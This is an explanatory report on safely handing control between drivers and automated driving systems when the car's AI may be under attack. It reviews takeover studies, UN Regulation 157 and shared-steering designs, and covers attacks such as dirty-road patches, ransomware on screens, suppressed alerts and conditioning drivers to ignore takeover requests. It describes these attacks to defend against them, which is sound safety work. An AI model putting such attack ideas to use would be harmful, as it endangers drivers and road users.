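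A few seconds into each 15-second trial, the researchers added a constant error to the steering, and the car began to drift towards the edge of the road. They measured the severity of the error by how long the car would take to reach the edge if the driver did nothing, and varied this time from 2.2 to 19.5 seconds. In half of the 192 trials, participants also had to count particular letters they heard, a task that occupies the mind but leaves the eyes free.

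Mole and colleagues compare this failure to a car that loses track of a lane boundary and follows another marking instead. A dirty-road patch has much the same effect, so the experiment is unusually relevant to attacks, although it did not involve one.

Drivers responded later when the drift was gentler, but still had more time left when they took over. Without the letter task, the average time left was roughly 0.33 seconds plus 0.36 seconds for every second the car would have taken to reach the edge. The table applies that formula to three cases.

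| Time to the road edge when the failure starts | Driver takes over after | Time left at takeover |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 0.95 seconds | 1.05 seconds |
| 5 seconds | 2.87 seconds | 2.13 seconds |
| 8 seconds | 4.79 seconds | 3.21 seconds |

For each extra second in the time budget, drivers therefore take almost two-thirds of a second longer to respond, so designers should not expect doubling the budget to double the safety margin. Drivers may respond later because they act once enough error has built up, which takes longer when the error is small.

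The letter task cut the time left at takeover by about 0.1 seconds and probably made responses more variable. Drivers doing the task also steered about 12% less sharply than others who took over with the same time left. These effects are small on average, but the differences are larger among the slowest responses, which are the ones that lead to crashes. To estimate those differences, the researchers simulated new drivers with their statistical model and counted any takeover with less than half a second left as a failure to stay on the road.

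| Time to the road edge when the failure starts | Predicted to leave the road, no letter task | Predicted to leave the road, with letter task |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 1.3% | 4.4% |
| More than 4 seconds | About 0.5% | About 1.5% |

The predicted outcome is much worse if drivers are surprised. Mole and colleagues considered failures on two typical British bends, where the automation stops turning the wheel and the car goes straight. The car would leave its lane in 1.6 seconds on the rural bend at 60 mph and in 2.7 seconds on the motorway bend at 70 mph. If drivers responded one second later than in the experiment, more than 75% of these failures would end with the car out of its lane. A one-second delay is plausible, because earlier research found that drivers respond to a takeover request about one second later if they have never experienced one before.

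The researchers regard their predictions as a lower bound because their participants had no traffic to deal with, looked straight ahead and met one failure after another. The simulator may have slowed participants down, though, because it lacked the motion and vehicle sounds that can alert a driver. Still, they were supervising Level 2 automation with their hands on the wheel, and they had at least 2.2 seconds before the car reached the road edge. Sato and colleagues' dirty-road patch took the car out of its lane in less than half that time.

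Choosing drivers with fast average responses would not solve the problem. About 61% of the predicted variation in takeover timing came from the same person responding differently from one trial to the next, and about 35% came from differences between people. These shares are approximate because the analysis included only 19 people, but they suggest that it is not safe to assume a driver who responded quickly last time will do so again.

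### Checking on the driver after the takeover

A takeover can still go wrong after the driver has control. In *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to predict such failures a few seconds ahead. They sat 41 people, aged 20 to 35, in the cockpit of a production car surrounded by screens. The simulated car travelled at 100 km/h towards roadworks that blocked its lane, while the driver watched the road, watched a video, played a phone game or read a book. The car signalled the driver to take over 4, 6, 8 or 10 seconds before it would reach the roadworks, and the driver had to brake and move into the next lane.

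Each person did this 32 times, for 1,312 takeovers in all. The researchers tested their model on 200 takeovers that ended in a collision, which they say were about 57.3% of all collisions. That implies roughly 350 collisions, or more than a quarter of the takeovers, even though every driver had received a request. The figure is a poor estimate of the crash rate on real roads, because the scenario was demanding, with other cars close together in the next lane, and nobody could get hurt. But it shows that a request several seconds ahead doesn't guarantee a safe takeover.

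The model simulates a driver who misjudges distances, gives extra weight to objects that approach quickly, and acts after a delay. After a takeover, the software compares the car's movement over the last half-second with the movement that different settings of these human limitations would produce. It keeps adjusting the settings to fit the real driver and uses them to simulate the next three seconds.

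| Warning given at least this long before the collision | Adaptive model | Simulated driver without the limitations | Assuming every car keeps its speed and direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 89.5% | 41.5% | 22.0% |
| 1 second | 80.5% | 12.0% | 19.5% |
| 2 seconds | 58.5% | 0.0% | 15.0% |

These results are promising but incomplete, because Sun and colleagues tested the model only on takeovers that ended in a collision. A model that predicted a collision every time would have scored 100%. Nobody can tell from these figures how often the adaptive model would interrupt a driver who was doing fine.

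They also found that changes in the model's settings often coincided with unusual eye movements, and they take this as evidence that the model tracks something real about the driver. This evidence is weaker than it looks because many of the matches could have happened by chance. Any overlap in time counted as a match, and one measure was defined so that 35% of each drive counted as unusual.

In one example, the driver took over, then changed lanes and hit a car coming from behind. The collision happened 9.4 seconds after the takeover, and the model predicted it 2.6 seconds beforehand. That would be enough time for the car to brake or stop the driver accelerating, but a car under attack might misjudge where the other vehicles are. The prediction would then be wrong too, and acting on it could spoil a good takeover.

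### A rule for choosing what to do

Suppose a car suspects an attack and can continue, request a takeover or perform a minimal risk manoeuvre. A simple rule is to choose the option with the lowest expected harm. It needs four probabilities:

- p is the probability of an attack.
- q is the probability that an attack causes a crash if the car continues.
- f is the probability that the driver fails, so that the takeover ends in a crash.
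- m is the probability that the minimal risk manoeuvre ends in a crash.

If every crash does the same harm, the expected harm is p × q for continuing, f for a takeover and m for the minimal risk manoeuvre. A takeover request is better than continuing when:

p × q > f

The table shows three cases. All the inputs are invented. The values of p for a single alarm and for three agreeing detectors come from the earlier detector example.

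| | Low suspicion, ample time | High suspicion, ample time | High suspicion, two seconds left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of an attack (p) | 1 in 3,300 | 1 in 4.5 | 1 in 4.5 |
| Probability that an attack causes a crash (q) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Expected harm of continuing (p × q) | 0.00015 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Expected harm of a takeover (f) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.4 |
| Expected harm of a minimal risk manoeuvre (m) | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
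| Best option | Continue | Request a takeover | Minimal risk manoeuvre |

Handing control to the driver is the safest choice when suspicion of an attack is high and there is ample time. When suspicion is low, the handover is more dangerous than the possible attack. With two seconds left, a takeover request is the worst of the three options and does more expected harm than continuing, because more than three times out of four there is no attack and the car would startle the driver into grabbing the wheel unnecessarily.

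The minimal risk manoeuvre in the last case would have to be hard braking in the lane. At 72 km/h the car has 40 metres left and needs 33 to stop, so it has no time to find a safe place at the roadside. Even with more time, a car that uses false lane lines to find the hard shoulder could steer into a barrier, so designers should base the manoeuvre on sensors that the attack has not affected.

The result depends heavily on f. At f = 0.01, the car should request a takeover once the probability of an attack exceeds 2%. If f were 0.27, roughly the collision rate in the roadworks experiment, that threshold would rise to 54%, and the minimal risk manoeuvre would be the best option in both high-suspicion cases. Carmakers who plan to rely on the driver therefore need a good estimate of how often drivers fail, for the particular speed, traffic and time available.

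The rule does not account for ignored requests or for the severity of crashes. If the driver ignores a request, the car is still driving itself and has not crashed, but there is less time left. A car that stops in a fast lane may be hit by a lorry, while one that crashes after slowing to 30 km/h may do little damage. Designers can account for severity by multiplying each probability by the harm of the crash it refers to.

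### Why slowing down can be the best first step

A fourth option is for the car to slow down while it gathers evidence or waits for the driver. In the 100-metre example, the driver who was reading needed 4 seconds before braking and hit the hazard at 46 km/h. Suppose the car instead starts to slow at just 1 metre per second squared when it requests the takeover. Four seconds later it is travelling at 58 km/h and has 28 metres left. The driver can now stop in 21 metres, which leaves the car 7 metres short of the hazard.

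Slowing down improves several inputs to the rule. The driver is less likely to fail, the attack is less likely to cause a crash, and any crash does less harm. The car also has more time to compare its sensor readings, and it can speed up again if they agree.

The drawback is that the car will usually slow unnecessarily. Suppose that, in the low-suspicion case, slowing reduces q from 0.5 to 0.3. The expected harm of continuing falls from 0.00015 to 0.00009, so slowing is worthwhile only if it adds less than 0.00006 to the risk of a crash. Easing off on an empty road probably meets that condition, but slowing sharply in front of a lorry does not, so the car should check behind it before deciding how much to slow.

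Slowing helps less once a dirty-road patch has taken effect. A car that follows the same false curve at three-quarters of the speed leaves its lane in 1.2 seconds instead of 0.9. An attentive driver would still react too late, although the car would have 44% less kinetic energy in a crash. The car has to slow before it reaches the patch to give the driver a realistic chance of correcting in time.

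### The timing rules in UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157, which sets the rules for Level 3 lane keeping, limits carmakers' choice about timing. It calls the takeover request a transition demand. The regulation came into force in January 2021 (United Nations, 2020). A revision that took effect in January 2023 raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h and added provisions on lane changes and minimal risk manoeuvres (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*, 2021).

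| Situation | What the car must do |
|---|---|
| A planned event, such as the end of the permitted road | Issue the demand early enough to stop before the event if the driver never responds |
| An unplanned event or a failure | Issue the demand as soon as it detects the problem |
| No response after 4 seconds | Have made the demand more urgent by this point |
| No response after 10 seconds | It may begin a minimal risk manoeuvre from this point, but not before |
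| A severe failure of the vehicle or the lane-keeping system | It may begin the manoeuvre immediately |

The car keeps driving while it waits for the driver to respond, and it may slow down. It must switch off whatever the driver was watching on its built-in displays. A UN working group sent a further supplement for a vote in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, so some details may have changed.

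Ten seconds is enough for a comfortable takeover, which takes eight to ten, but it is too long for many attacks. At 72 km/h the car covers 200 metres in ten seconds, twice the distance to the hazard in the example. The exception for severe failures might not help, because a deceived car's equipment is working normally and it is unclear whether a suspected attack would count. The regulation separately requires an emergency manoeuvre when a collision is imminent, but this depends on the car detecting the danger. In a silent failure, the car never issues a takeover demand, so none of these time periods begins.

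Carmakers could reduce the problem by having the car ask the driver to take over early when an attack is strongly suspected, and slow down while it waits, as the rules already allow. Regulators could also specify whether a car may begin the manoeuvre sooner when independent sensors give conflicting readings of where the road is.

### Handing over gradually

So far, control has passed from car to driver in one step. A car can also hand over gradually through shared control. In the simplest version, called torque blending, the steering system adds the driver's turning force to the automation's:

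total torque = driver's torque + w × automation's torque

The weight w runs from 1, when the automation steers with full force, to 0, when the driver steers alone. The car hands over control gradually by lowering w over several seconds.

Most partly automated cars already use a version of this for lane centring, according to *Haptics based multi-level collaborative steering control for automated driving* (Nakade, Fuchs and colleagues, 2023). The weight stays between 0 and 1, and a driver who steers away from the planned path feels the wheel pull back towards it. If the driver pushes harder than a set threshold, the weight drops to zero.

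The automation's pull on the steering wheel might alert a driver to a false lane, but it also resists the driver's correction. In a hypothetical example, if the driver applies 3 newton metres of torque to the right while the deceived automation applies 4 to the left, the net torque is 1 newton metre to the left.

| Weight of the automation (w) | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 newton metre to the left: the car keeps leaving its lane |
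| 0.5 | 1 newton metre to the right: the car turns back weakly |
| 0 | 3 newton metres to the right: the driver has full effect |

In one of Nakade and colleagues' bench tests, a driver steered a slalom while the automation steered straight ahead. In the setting that kept the automation's resistance constant, the steering followed the average of the two. Averaging is reasonable when both paths are safe, but if an attack directs the automation towards an oncoming lorry, a path halfway between the lorry and the real lane is still dangerous.

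In another proposed design, the car adjusts its planned path if the driver keeps steering away from it. In simpler systems, the car returns to its original path as soon as the driver relaxes. This would matter during an attack, because a driver who has steered back into the lane should not have to keep fighting the wheel. The design has been tested in a real car at 60 km/h, but the car followed a preset path using satellite positioning and did not have to find a lane with its cameras.

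In *An Adaptive Transition Framework for Game-Theoretic Based Takeover*, Shehmar, Taylor and Hashemi (2025) manage the handover by modeling the driver and the automation as two players in a game. Each player has a penalty that rises with the car's distance from a reference path and with steering effort. The software calculates a Nash equilibrium, a pair of steering actions where neither player can lower its own penalty by changing only its own action. During the handover, the method adjusts how much distance from the path counts in each player's penalty. As the driver's share of control rises, the automation gains less from steering.

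They compared several ways to change the shares, including an instant switch, a steady change and an equal split. In their own adaptive version, the automation's share is:

automation's share = the smaller of 1 and (0.5 + k₁ × distance from the path + k₂ × heading error)

The constants k₁ and k₂ set how strongly the share responds to errors. The automation keeps at least half the control during the transition and gains more when the car strays from the path, which makes sense if the driver is struggling. In simulated lane changes at 120 km/h, the adaptive version produced the smallest total error. In the double lane change, even the equal split reduced the error by 10.64% compared with an instant switch.

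Shehmar and colleagues have so far tested this handover only with mathematical models of drivers. They recorded ten people steering manually in a simulator and built a model from each person's data. They plan to test the method with people.

They also rely on the reference path being correct. A dirty-road patch makes it wrong, so the driver loses more control the further they steer back towards the real lane. Suppose the false lane lies 1 metre to the left of the real one, and k₁ is 0.5 per metre (an invented value). A driver who keeps the car in the middle of the real lane is 1 metre from the reference path, so the automation's share rises from 0.5 to 1 and the driver's falls to zero.

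### How much weight should a suspected AI keep?

When the driver is already steering, an AI suspected of being under attack should lose all its influence over the steering at once. Cutting it off when nobody is holding the wheel could cause the crash this is meant to prevent, because a car that stops turning on a typical rural bend leaves its lane in 1.6 seconds.

The weight should therefore depend on what the driver is doing as well as on how strongly the car suspects an attack:

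| What the driver is doing | Weight for the suspected steering | What else the car should do |
|---|---|---|
| Not holding the wheel | Low but not zero, with a limit on how fast the wheel can turn | Slow down and steer by an unaffected source, such as the map, if it has one |
| Holding the wheel without resisting | Falls to zero over a few seconds | Tell the driver that the assistance is ending |
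| Steering firmly against the automation | Zero at once | Keep any braking that an unaffected sensor supports |

Whoever has final authority, a driver who is steering correctly should not have to overpower automated steering that relies on a lane detector suspected of being under attack. But some drivers resist the automation because they are confused or have misread the road, and turning it off leaves them without help during the seconds when they tend to overcorrect.

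Cars could help drivers steer without knowing where the lane is, for example by resisting very fast movements of the wheel without pulling it towards any path. This would dampen an overcorrection to either side even if the lane lines were false. But it might also slow the sharp correction that a driver needs during a swerve, so researchers would have to test it in both situations before a carmaker relied on it.

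### When the AI can drive again

Once the driver has steered past the altered patch, the car has to determine when it can offer to resume steering. Many current cars use a rule that is poorly suited to this situation. Nakade and colleagues describe lane-centring systems that switch back on as soon as the driver's force on the wheel falls below the threshold. This is convenient after a driver avoids a pothole, but after an attack, a driver who steers back into the lane and relaxes could immediately return control to software that is still following the false lane.

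A safer design would require four conditions before the suspected function resumes.

The first condition for returning control to the car is that it has identified the cause of the trouble or left it behind. Driving away from a dirty-road patch helps because the patch stays where it is, but the effects of other attacks may stay with the car. Three of the four production cars in Wang and colleagues' tests retained a sign after it was out of sight. Such a car has to delete the suspect sign before it resumes driving. A backdoor also stays with the car, so if the car cannot link the trouble to a place, the suspected function should stay off for the rest of the trip.

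The second condition is that independent sensors agree again. Suppose the probability of an attack is 1 in 4.5 and the car's checks are as good as the 2023 shared-map detector, so that each misses 8.5% of attacks and raises no alarm on 97% of clean road. One clean result lowers the probability to about 1 in 41, and two independent ones lower it to about 1 in 460. In the invented example, where a takeover was worthwhile above 1 in 50, the car would need two clean results before it resumed driving.

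Repeating the same check does not count as a second result, because the results are not independent. A weak check is hardly worth waiting for. The same detector usually missed half-metre shifts, so a clean result against them would lower the probability from 1 in 4.5 to 1 in 4.8 at best.

The third condition is the driver's consent, given by a deliberate action such as pressing a button. UN Regulation 157 already requires a deliberate action to switch on a Level 3 system. Silence should not count as consent. *ELI* (Vasquez, Negroni and colleagues, 2026) mentions an earlier interface in which the car changed lanes unless the driver vetoed it within a limited time. That may be acceptable for a routine lane change, but a driver whose car has just swerved may be too shaken to notice the prompt.

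*ELI* is a spoken interface that lets the driver and the car propose manoeuvres, disagree and suggest alternatives. In a simulator study with 28 people, it led to fewer lane departures than an ordinary takeover request. A conversation like this could help a driver decide whether to let the car resume driving. However, Vasquez and colleagues treat what the sensors detect as objective and not open to disagreement, and reserve negotiation for choices such as when to change lanes. An attack puts what the sensors detect in dispute, so a deceived car that checked the driver's account against its own data could reject a correct report.

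A driver's consent is also weak evidence that the car can safely take back control. Drivers may agree because they want to get back to their messages, and they cannot see whether the software is still vulnerable. The car should ask for consent only after it has met the other conditions.

The fourth condition is that the car should save a record of the event before it resumes automated driving. The record should include the location, the software version, the driver's and the automation's steering, the readings that disagreed and the camera images. The car can then drive more cautiously at the same spot next time.

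The evidence for these conditions is uneven:

| Condition | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|
| Cause identified or left behind | When production cars forget a sign, but not whether they can then resume safely |
| Independent sensors agree | Detectors that raise an alarm, but not their use in deciding when to resume |
| Driver's consent | Spoken agreement on manoeuvres in a simulator, but not after an attack |
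| Record of the event | German Level 4 rules require a record, but this is a legal duty and not a tested safeguard |

None of these tests covered a complete cycle in which an attack deceives the car, the driver takes over and the car later resumes driving. A simulator study could do this fairly cheaply by placing a second dirty-road patch a few kilometres after the first. It could compare cars that resume automatically with cars that wait until all four conditions are met, and measure how many crashes the wait prevents and how many drivers lose patience with it.

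The car can take back control in stages. If only the camera is suspect, the car could use radar to resume control of its speed while the driver continues to steer. The driver would have less to do but would still be watching the road when the car reached the next adversarial patch. The car could resume steering once the camera's readings have matched the map over a longer stretch of road. Each time the car resumes control, it may have to hand it back again, so it should wait until the driver has settled, and should not offer to resume if it is likely to need the driver again within a minute or two.

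## Attacks on alerts, displays and shared steering

A car that passes control back and forth with its driver needs takeover requests, a display, a button to resume automation, and a steering wheel that both can turn. An attacker can target each of these. Driver–AI collaboration therefore creates some weaknesses while protecting against others. For example, an attacker can't block a takeover request in a robotaxi with no human backup, because the robotaxi never sends one.

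If an attacker suppresses a takeover request, the driver may continue reading or doing something else when they need to take control. A false request can startle the driver into taking over when the automation was driving safely. A falsified display can hide a real hazard or show one that doesn't exist, and a faked button press could return control to the automation without the driver's consent. Interference with the steering can make it harder for the driver to correct the car's course.

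Most of these attacks, unlike stickers on a stop sign, require access to the car's electronics. They are probably rarer for that reason, but researchers at Keen Security Lab have gained such access and steered a commercial car remotely.

### Deceiving the AI, the driver or both

| Deceived party | Example | What the car does | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI | An altered stop sign | Drives into the junction | A driver who is watching the road |
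| The driver | A false warning that the steering has failed | Drives correctly | The car, if it can check what its own screen shows |
| Both | A dirty-road patch, with the false lane drawn on the display | Leaves its lane | A driver who believes the road and not the display |

Deceiving both does not always take two attacks, because one patch of dirt can mislead the steering and falsify the display.

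An attacker can also cause a crash by deceiving only the driver, because taking over is risky even when the car is driving well. A false warning could make a driver steer sharply away from a correct path, and the car might then wrongly flag its lane detector as faulty. This complicates the earlier argument for treating a driver's resistance as evidence that the AI is under attack.

### False messages on the centre screen

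In *Investigating drivers’ responses to cyber-attacks while conducting non-driving related tasks*, Ban and Jeon tested 45 people with an average age of 25 in a simulated Level 4 car travelling at 55 mph. Fifteen had no other task, fifteen typed on a laptop, and fifteen typed while playing a spoken word game. After almost two minutes, a simulated attack caused a beep to sound and a message of about 25 words to appear on the centre screen.

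Each participant got six messages over six drives. Three concerned safety: a changed destination, a frozen screen, and an instruction to slow down because of a false speed reading. The others showed a stranger's name and phone, confirmed that old text messages had gone out again, and announced a false 45-minute delay. The researchers timed how long participants took to press a pedal. During two of the drives, the researchers also paused the simulator and asked participants about the road.

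| | No other task | Typing | Typing and word game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to press the pedal | 3.79 seconds | 4.57 seconds | 4.62 seconds |
| Awareness of the road (100 is best) | 84 | 29 | 30 |
| Workload score | 32 | 42 | 41 |

One task removed most of the drivers' awareness of the road, and a second made little difference. A car at that speed travels 20 metres during the delay of about 0.8 seconds. After the message appeared, drivers with two tasks looked at the laptop more and the centre screen less than the others did.

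Drivers did not respond faster to the safety messages than to the others. The kind of message significantly affected only how much effort drivers reported. The size of that effect is unclear because Ban and Jeon give an overall effort score of 33 for the safety messages, which is impossible if the scores for the three groups range from about 40 to 45, as they also report.

Every participant pressed the pedal, but this is weak evidence that they believed the messages, because the pedal was the only response the researchers allowed and could mean braking, acknowledging an alert or restarting the screen. Judging by the response times, many participants probably pressed it before they had finished reading, since 25 words take roughly six seconds at a typical speed of about four words a second. If drivers do the same on a real road, an attacker may need only a convincing beep to make them act.

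### Ransomware during an overtaking manoeuvre

Payre, Perelló-March and Birrell (2023), in *Under pressure*, studied what drivers do when the display fails but the car keeps driving correctly. In a moving-base simulator, 37 people rode in a Level 3 car while doing a word search on paper. The researchers told them they were ultimately responsible if the system failed and could take over at any time. The car never issued a takeover request.

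Each participant completed three drives, one without a failure and two with a failure that began as the car overtook another vehicle. In the silent failure, the turn signals did not show on the centre screen or the instrument panel. In the other failure, a ransomware message addressed the participant by name and demanded £200 in Bitcoin to protect their personal data.

Six of the 32 people with usable data took over after the silent failure, and nine of 33 did after the ransomware. Nobody took over in the drive without a failure. The researchers state in their abstract that the ransomware led to more takeovers, but the difference was not statistically significant. The ransomware had a clearer effect on the word search, which 24 people resumed after the ransomware and 32 after the silent failure.

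One participant took over and crashed 4.02 seconds after the ransomware appeared. The automation had been driving normally, so the crash probably would not have happened if the driver had left it on. An attack that does not affect the steering could therefore still injure somebody, although a single crash cannot show how common the problem is.

Most participants let the car continue, which was the safer choice here. But they could not have known this, because an attacker who can take over a screen might also have reached the steering. Letting the car continue would have been a serious mistake if the ransomware had been the first sign of a wider attack.

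A message can also do harm by holding the driver's attention. Ban and Jeon cite Payre's research, in which some drivers looked at ransomware for more than 12 seconds. At 60 mph, a car covers over 320 metres in that time.

### Passengers in a robotaxi

A robotaxi passenger may have no controls to take over during an attack. In *Human-Centric Impacts of Cyberattacks on Autonomous Vehicle User Interactions*, Alam, Sabaliauskaite and colleagues (2026) put 50 people in the front passenger seat of a simulator for three rides through a virtual Coventry. One ride was normal, one changed route without explanation, and in another a ransomware message locked the passenger's tablet and demanded payment to resume the trip. The researchers varied the order of the rides.

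| Average rating out of 5 | Normal ride | Route change | Ransomware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety | 3.78 | 2.64 | 2.29 |
| Trust | 3.42 | 2.79 | 2.62 |
| Perceived risk | 2.57 | 3.50 | 3.71 |
| Intention to use the service | 2.98 | 2.21 | 1.92 |

The route change lowered trust almost as much as the ransomware did, and the difference was not statistically significant. People felt less safe with the ransomware, a small but statistically significant difference. Alam and colleagues infer that once passengers lose trust, a more severe attack does not reduce it much further, at least in the short term.

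These ratings do not show whether participants would have tried to stop the car or get out. The sample was also unusual, since 80% had a master's degree or a doctorate and most were under 31. Participants rode the same basic route several times, which may have made the change easier to spot than in an unfamiliar city.

The tablet's design matters more for shared control than the ratings. The tablet provided both trip information and the SOS function, so the ransomware locked the device a worried passenger would have used to get help.

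### An attack on a truck's instruments

These studies all took place in simulators. In *Factors Influencing Driver Response Toward an Instrument Cluster Cyberattack* (Lanigan, 2025), however, 50 people drove a 26,000-pound truck with no automation on public roads in Colorado. About halfway through the 20-mile drive, on a quiet road with a 40 mph limit and a shoulder wide enough to stop on, the speedometer and rev counter dropped to zero. Every warning light came on, including a red "stop engine" light, and a beep sounded twice a second. The attack lasted 60 seconds or until the driver had stopped, and it did not affect the steering or brakes.

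Lanigan compared drivers who knew nothing about the attack with two groups who knew that one might happen. One of the informed groups also got a three-step protocol, which was to check their surroundings, slow down and pull over. The professional drivers included truck drivers, bus drivers and firefighters.

| Information before the drive | Ordinary drivers who stopped | Professional drivers who stopped | Average time to release the accelerator fully |
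|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 11 | 5 of 6 | 30.3 seconds |
| Warning of a possible attack | 3 of 10 | 6 of 6 | 16.1 seconds |
| Warning and protocol | 10 of 10 | 7 of 7 | 7.5 seconds |

The protocol clearly helped ordinary drivers. Those who had it travelled an average of 224 metres during the attack, compared with 674 metres for those with only the warning and 828 metres for those with neither. The evidence for the warning alone is weaker. Drivers with only the warning spent more of the attack easing off the accelerator, but they were not significantly more likely to stop or quicker to react than drivers with neither.

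The published version of the study, *Impact of Cyber Threat Awareness on Driver Response*, concludes that awareness alone is not enough. That seems right for ordinary drivers, and it fits Aliebrahimi's simulator study, in which nearly all participants noticed a blank instrument panel but none stopped.

Every driver in the protocol group pulled over, but this is less surprising given that Lanigan had told them to do so shortly before the test. Nobody tested whether they would remember the instruction a year later. Lanigan filled the no-information group first and then randomly assigned people to the other two, so comparisons with the no-information group were not fully randomised. Lanigan counted drivers who never released the accelerator as taking 60 seconds to do so, which raises the average times.

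Even with the protocol, the average driver covered about 135 metres at 40 mph before fully releasing the accelerator. A protocol like this is useful when the instruments become unreliable but the truck still drives normally, though it would be far too slow if an attack made the truck swerve.

### Attacks through the steering wheel and through habit

Shared steering control can itself be attacked. *Generation of Time-Varying Impedance Attacks Against Haptic Shared Control Steering Systems* (Mohammadi and Malik, 2023) found in numerical simulations that an attacker who already had extensive access to such a system could make the interaction between the driver and the wheel unstable. No drivers took part, and the simulations do not establish how a person would cope or how likely such an attack is.

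In torque blending, setting the automation's weight to zero helps only if the component that sets the weight still works. If an attacker controls that component, the driver may be pushing against a wheel that no longer follows the designers' rules.

Attackers might also exploit drivers' habits. In 2026, Western University in Canada announced a project on how attackers could do this in Level 2 cars. Atrisha Sarkar leads it with Mohamed Zaki and Apurva Narayan, and the National Cybersecurity Consortium funds it. Sarkar is concerned that an attacker who understands how drivers respond to alerts, or how long they take to re-engage, could time an attack to do the most harm. The team is developing models of driver behaviour and testing scenarios in a simulator, but has not yet reported results.

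The idea is plausible even though individual drivers are hard to predict, because an attacker who targets many cars needs to know only what most drivers do. For example, an attacker could send a few harmless takeover requests every day until drivers began to ignore them, then wait for a real one.

### An alert that the attacked system cannot silence

A warning about an attack should not depend on the system under attack. In Ban and Jeon's experiment, the messages appeared on the compromised screen. Thirteen participants wanted spoken alerts that explained the attack, and six wanted alerts on the windscreen, but these would be no safer if the same computer produced them. Lanigan's attack, for example, affected the truck's sound as well as its dials.

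An independent alert path needs its own data, processor and way to reach the driver, such as a buzzer, a warning lamp or a vibrating seat. A separate buzzer is of little use if it sounds only when the deceived software triggers it. To warn of a dirty-road patch, the alert unit would need another way to estimate the lane's position, such as a map combined with satellite positioning.

The unit can also detect some attempts to stop the car from alerting the driver. For example, if the automation sends the unit a "working normally" signal ten times a second, the unit can alert the driver when the signal stops for half a second. This detects an attacker who cuts the connection, but not one who keeps sending the signal while blocking takeover requests.

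Adding a second path creates another way to send false alerts. Suppose, as an invented example, that an attacker has a 10% chance of compromising each of two independent paths:

| Rule for alerting the driver | Chance of blocking a needed request | Chance of sending a false one |
|---|---|---|
| Either path can alert the driver | 1% | 19% |
| Both paths must agree | 19% | 1% |

In the earlier invented figures, continuing through an attack led to a crash 50% of the time, and a takeover with ample time did so 1% of the time. A blocked takeover request would then be 50 times as harmful as a false one, so either path should be able to alert the driver unless attackers try to send false requests more than 50 times as often as they try to block real ones. This calculation leaves out the trust drivers lose with each false alert, so the second path might first tell the driver only to look at the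 road.

A lamp and a buzzer should be cheap, but an independent estimate of the lane is not. That independence is also easy to lose, because two units that run the same supplier's software may share a backdoor, and one intruder may compromise two units that receive remote updates through the same connection. A very simple unit without remote updates avoids the second problem, but the maker then has to recall the car to fix a mistake in the unit.

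None of the experiments above tested an independent alert, but researchers could adapt existing studies of faults to do so. TU Dresden (2022) describes a test-track study in which 36 people experienced either a false takeover warning or a critical situation with no warning. An attack that faked or suppressed takeover requests would look the same to a driver. In DEKRA's tests, a trained safety driver controlled the car with a joystick while participants believed it was driving itself. Researchers could use a similar set-up to compare drivers with and without an independent buzzer, and would not need to put a vulnerable car on the road.

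### An override that the software cannot refuse

Participants in Payre and colleagues' simulator could take over by tapping an icon on the touchscreen, turning the wheel or pressing a pedal. The ransomware appeared on that touchscreen, and drivers had to tap a button to return to the normal display, but the wheel and pedals still worked. If the icon had been the only way to take over, drivers would have had to dismiss the ransomware before they could steer.

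German law requires drivers to be able to override a Level 3 system at any time, but this protects them during an attack only if the compromised software cannot block the override. A firm pull on the wheel or a press of the brake should therefore cut off the automation's commands through separate hardware. Separation helped in Lanigan's truck, where the instrument panel used a different network from the main vehicle controls, so the attack could falsify the dials without affecting the brakes.

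A driver override that is independent of the automated system is harder to build for steering. Cutting all power to the steering motor would stop a malicious command, but it would also remove power assistance and make the wheel heavy to turn. In cars that transmit the driver's steering electronically, with no mechanical backup, an independent override needs a second electronic channel with its own sensors, motor and power supply. This adds cost, weight and parts that can fail.

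An attacker could also target the override. If they triggered it remotely while the driver was reading, nothing would be steering the car at the next bend. Designers can reduce this risk by requiring a physical action that a message on the car's network cannot fake. Resuming the automation should also require such an action, because an icon on a compromised screen is not proof that the driver consented.

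An override always lets drivers make mistakes, as the driver who crashed after the ransomware appeared did. Making the override harder to use would prevent some of these crashes, but it would also delay drivers whose cars really were leaving the lane. A better approach is to make needless takeovers less likely by telling drivers what to do when the display behaves strangely.

### When nobody can trust the display

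If the display may be false, the driver should judge the car by how it moves on the road:

| | The car is driving normally | The car is driving wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| The display looks normal | Carry on as usual | Take over at once |
| The display looks wrong | Look at the road, hold the wheel and prepare to stop somewhere safe | Take over at once |

The right response depends on the display only when the car is driving normally. In that case, the driver usually has time to avoid a sudden takeover. A driver faced with ransomware could hold the wheel lightly, let the car slow down, check the mirrors and then take over to pull in. This resembles Lanigan's protocol, except that an automated car can keep steering while the driver gets ready.

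The car needs a matching procedure. Once it detects signs that its display has been compromised, it should stop accepting commands from the touchscreen, slow down gently and use the independent alert to get the driver's attention. If the driver does not respond, it should carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre using sensors and controls that the attack has not affected. It could blank the screen to remove a distraction, but it would then need another way to give the driver instructions.

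This procedure should work even if the car cannot tell exactly how far the attack has spread. A compromised screen is weak evidence that the steering is also compromised, but the car may not be able to rule that out. Slowing down is a reasonable response either way, provided the attacker has not reached the brakes.

Lanigan's drivers were on a quiet road with a shoulder, and stopping on a motorway is riskier. An attacker could also exploit a rule that always stopped the car, and might choose where it stopped. The car should therefore move slowly to a safer place if its unaffected sensors allow it, and stop in its lane only if it can no longer steer reliably.

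If an attacker has disabled both alert paths and left the display looking normal, a Level 3 driver who is reading may have no reason to look up until the car begins to swerve. An override would come too late, so the car would still need an independent limit on how sharply the automation can steer.
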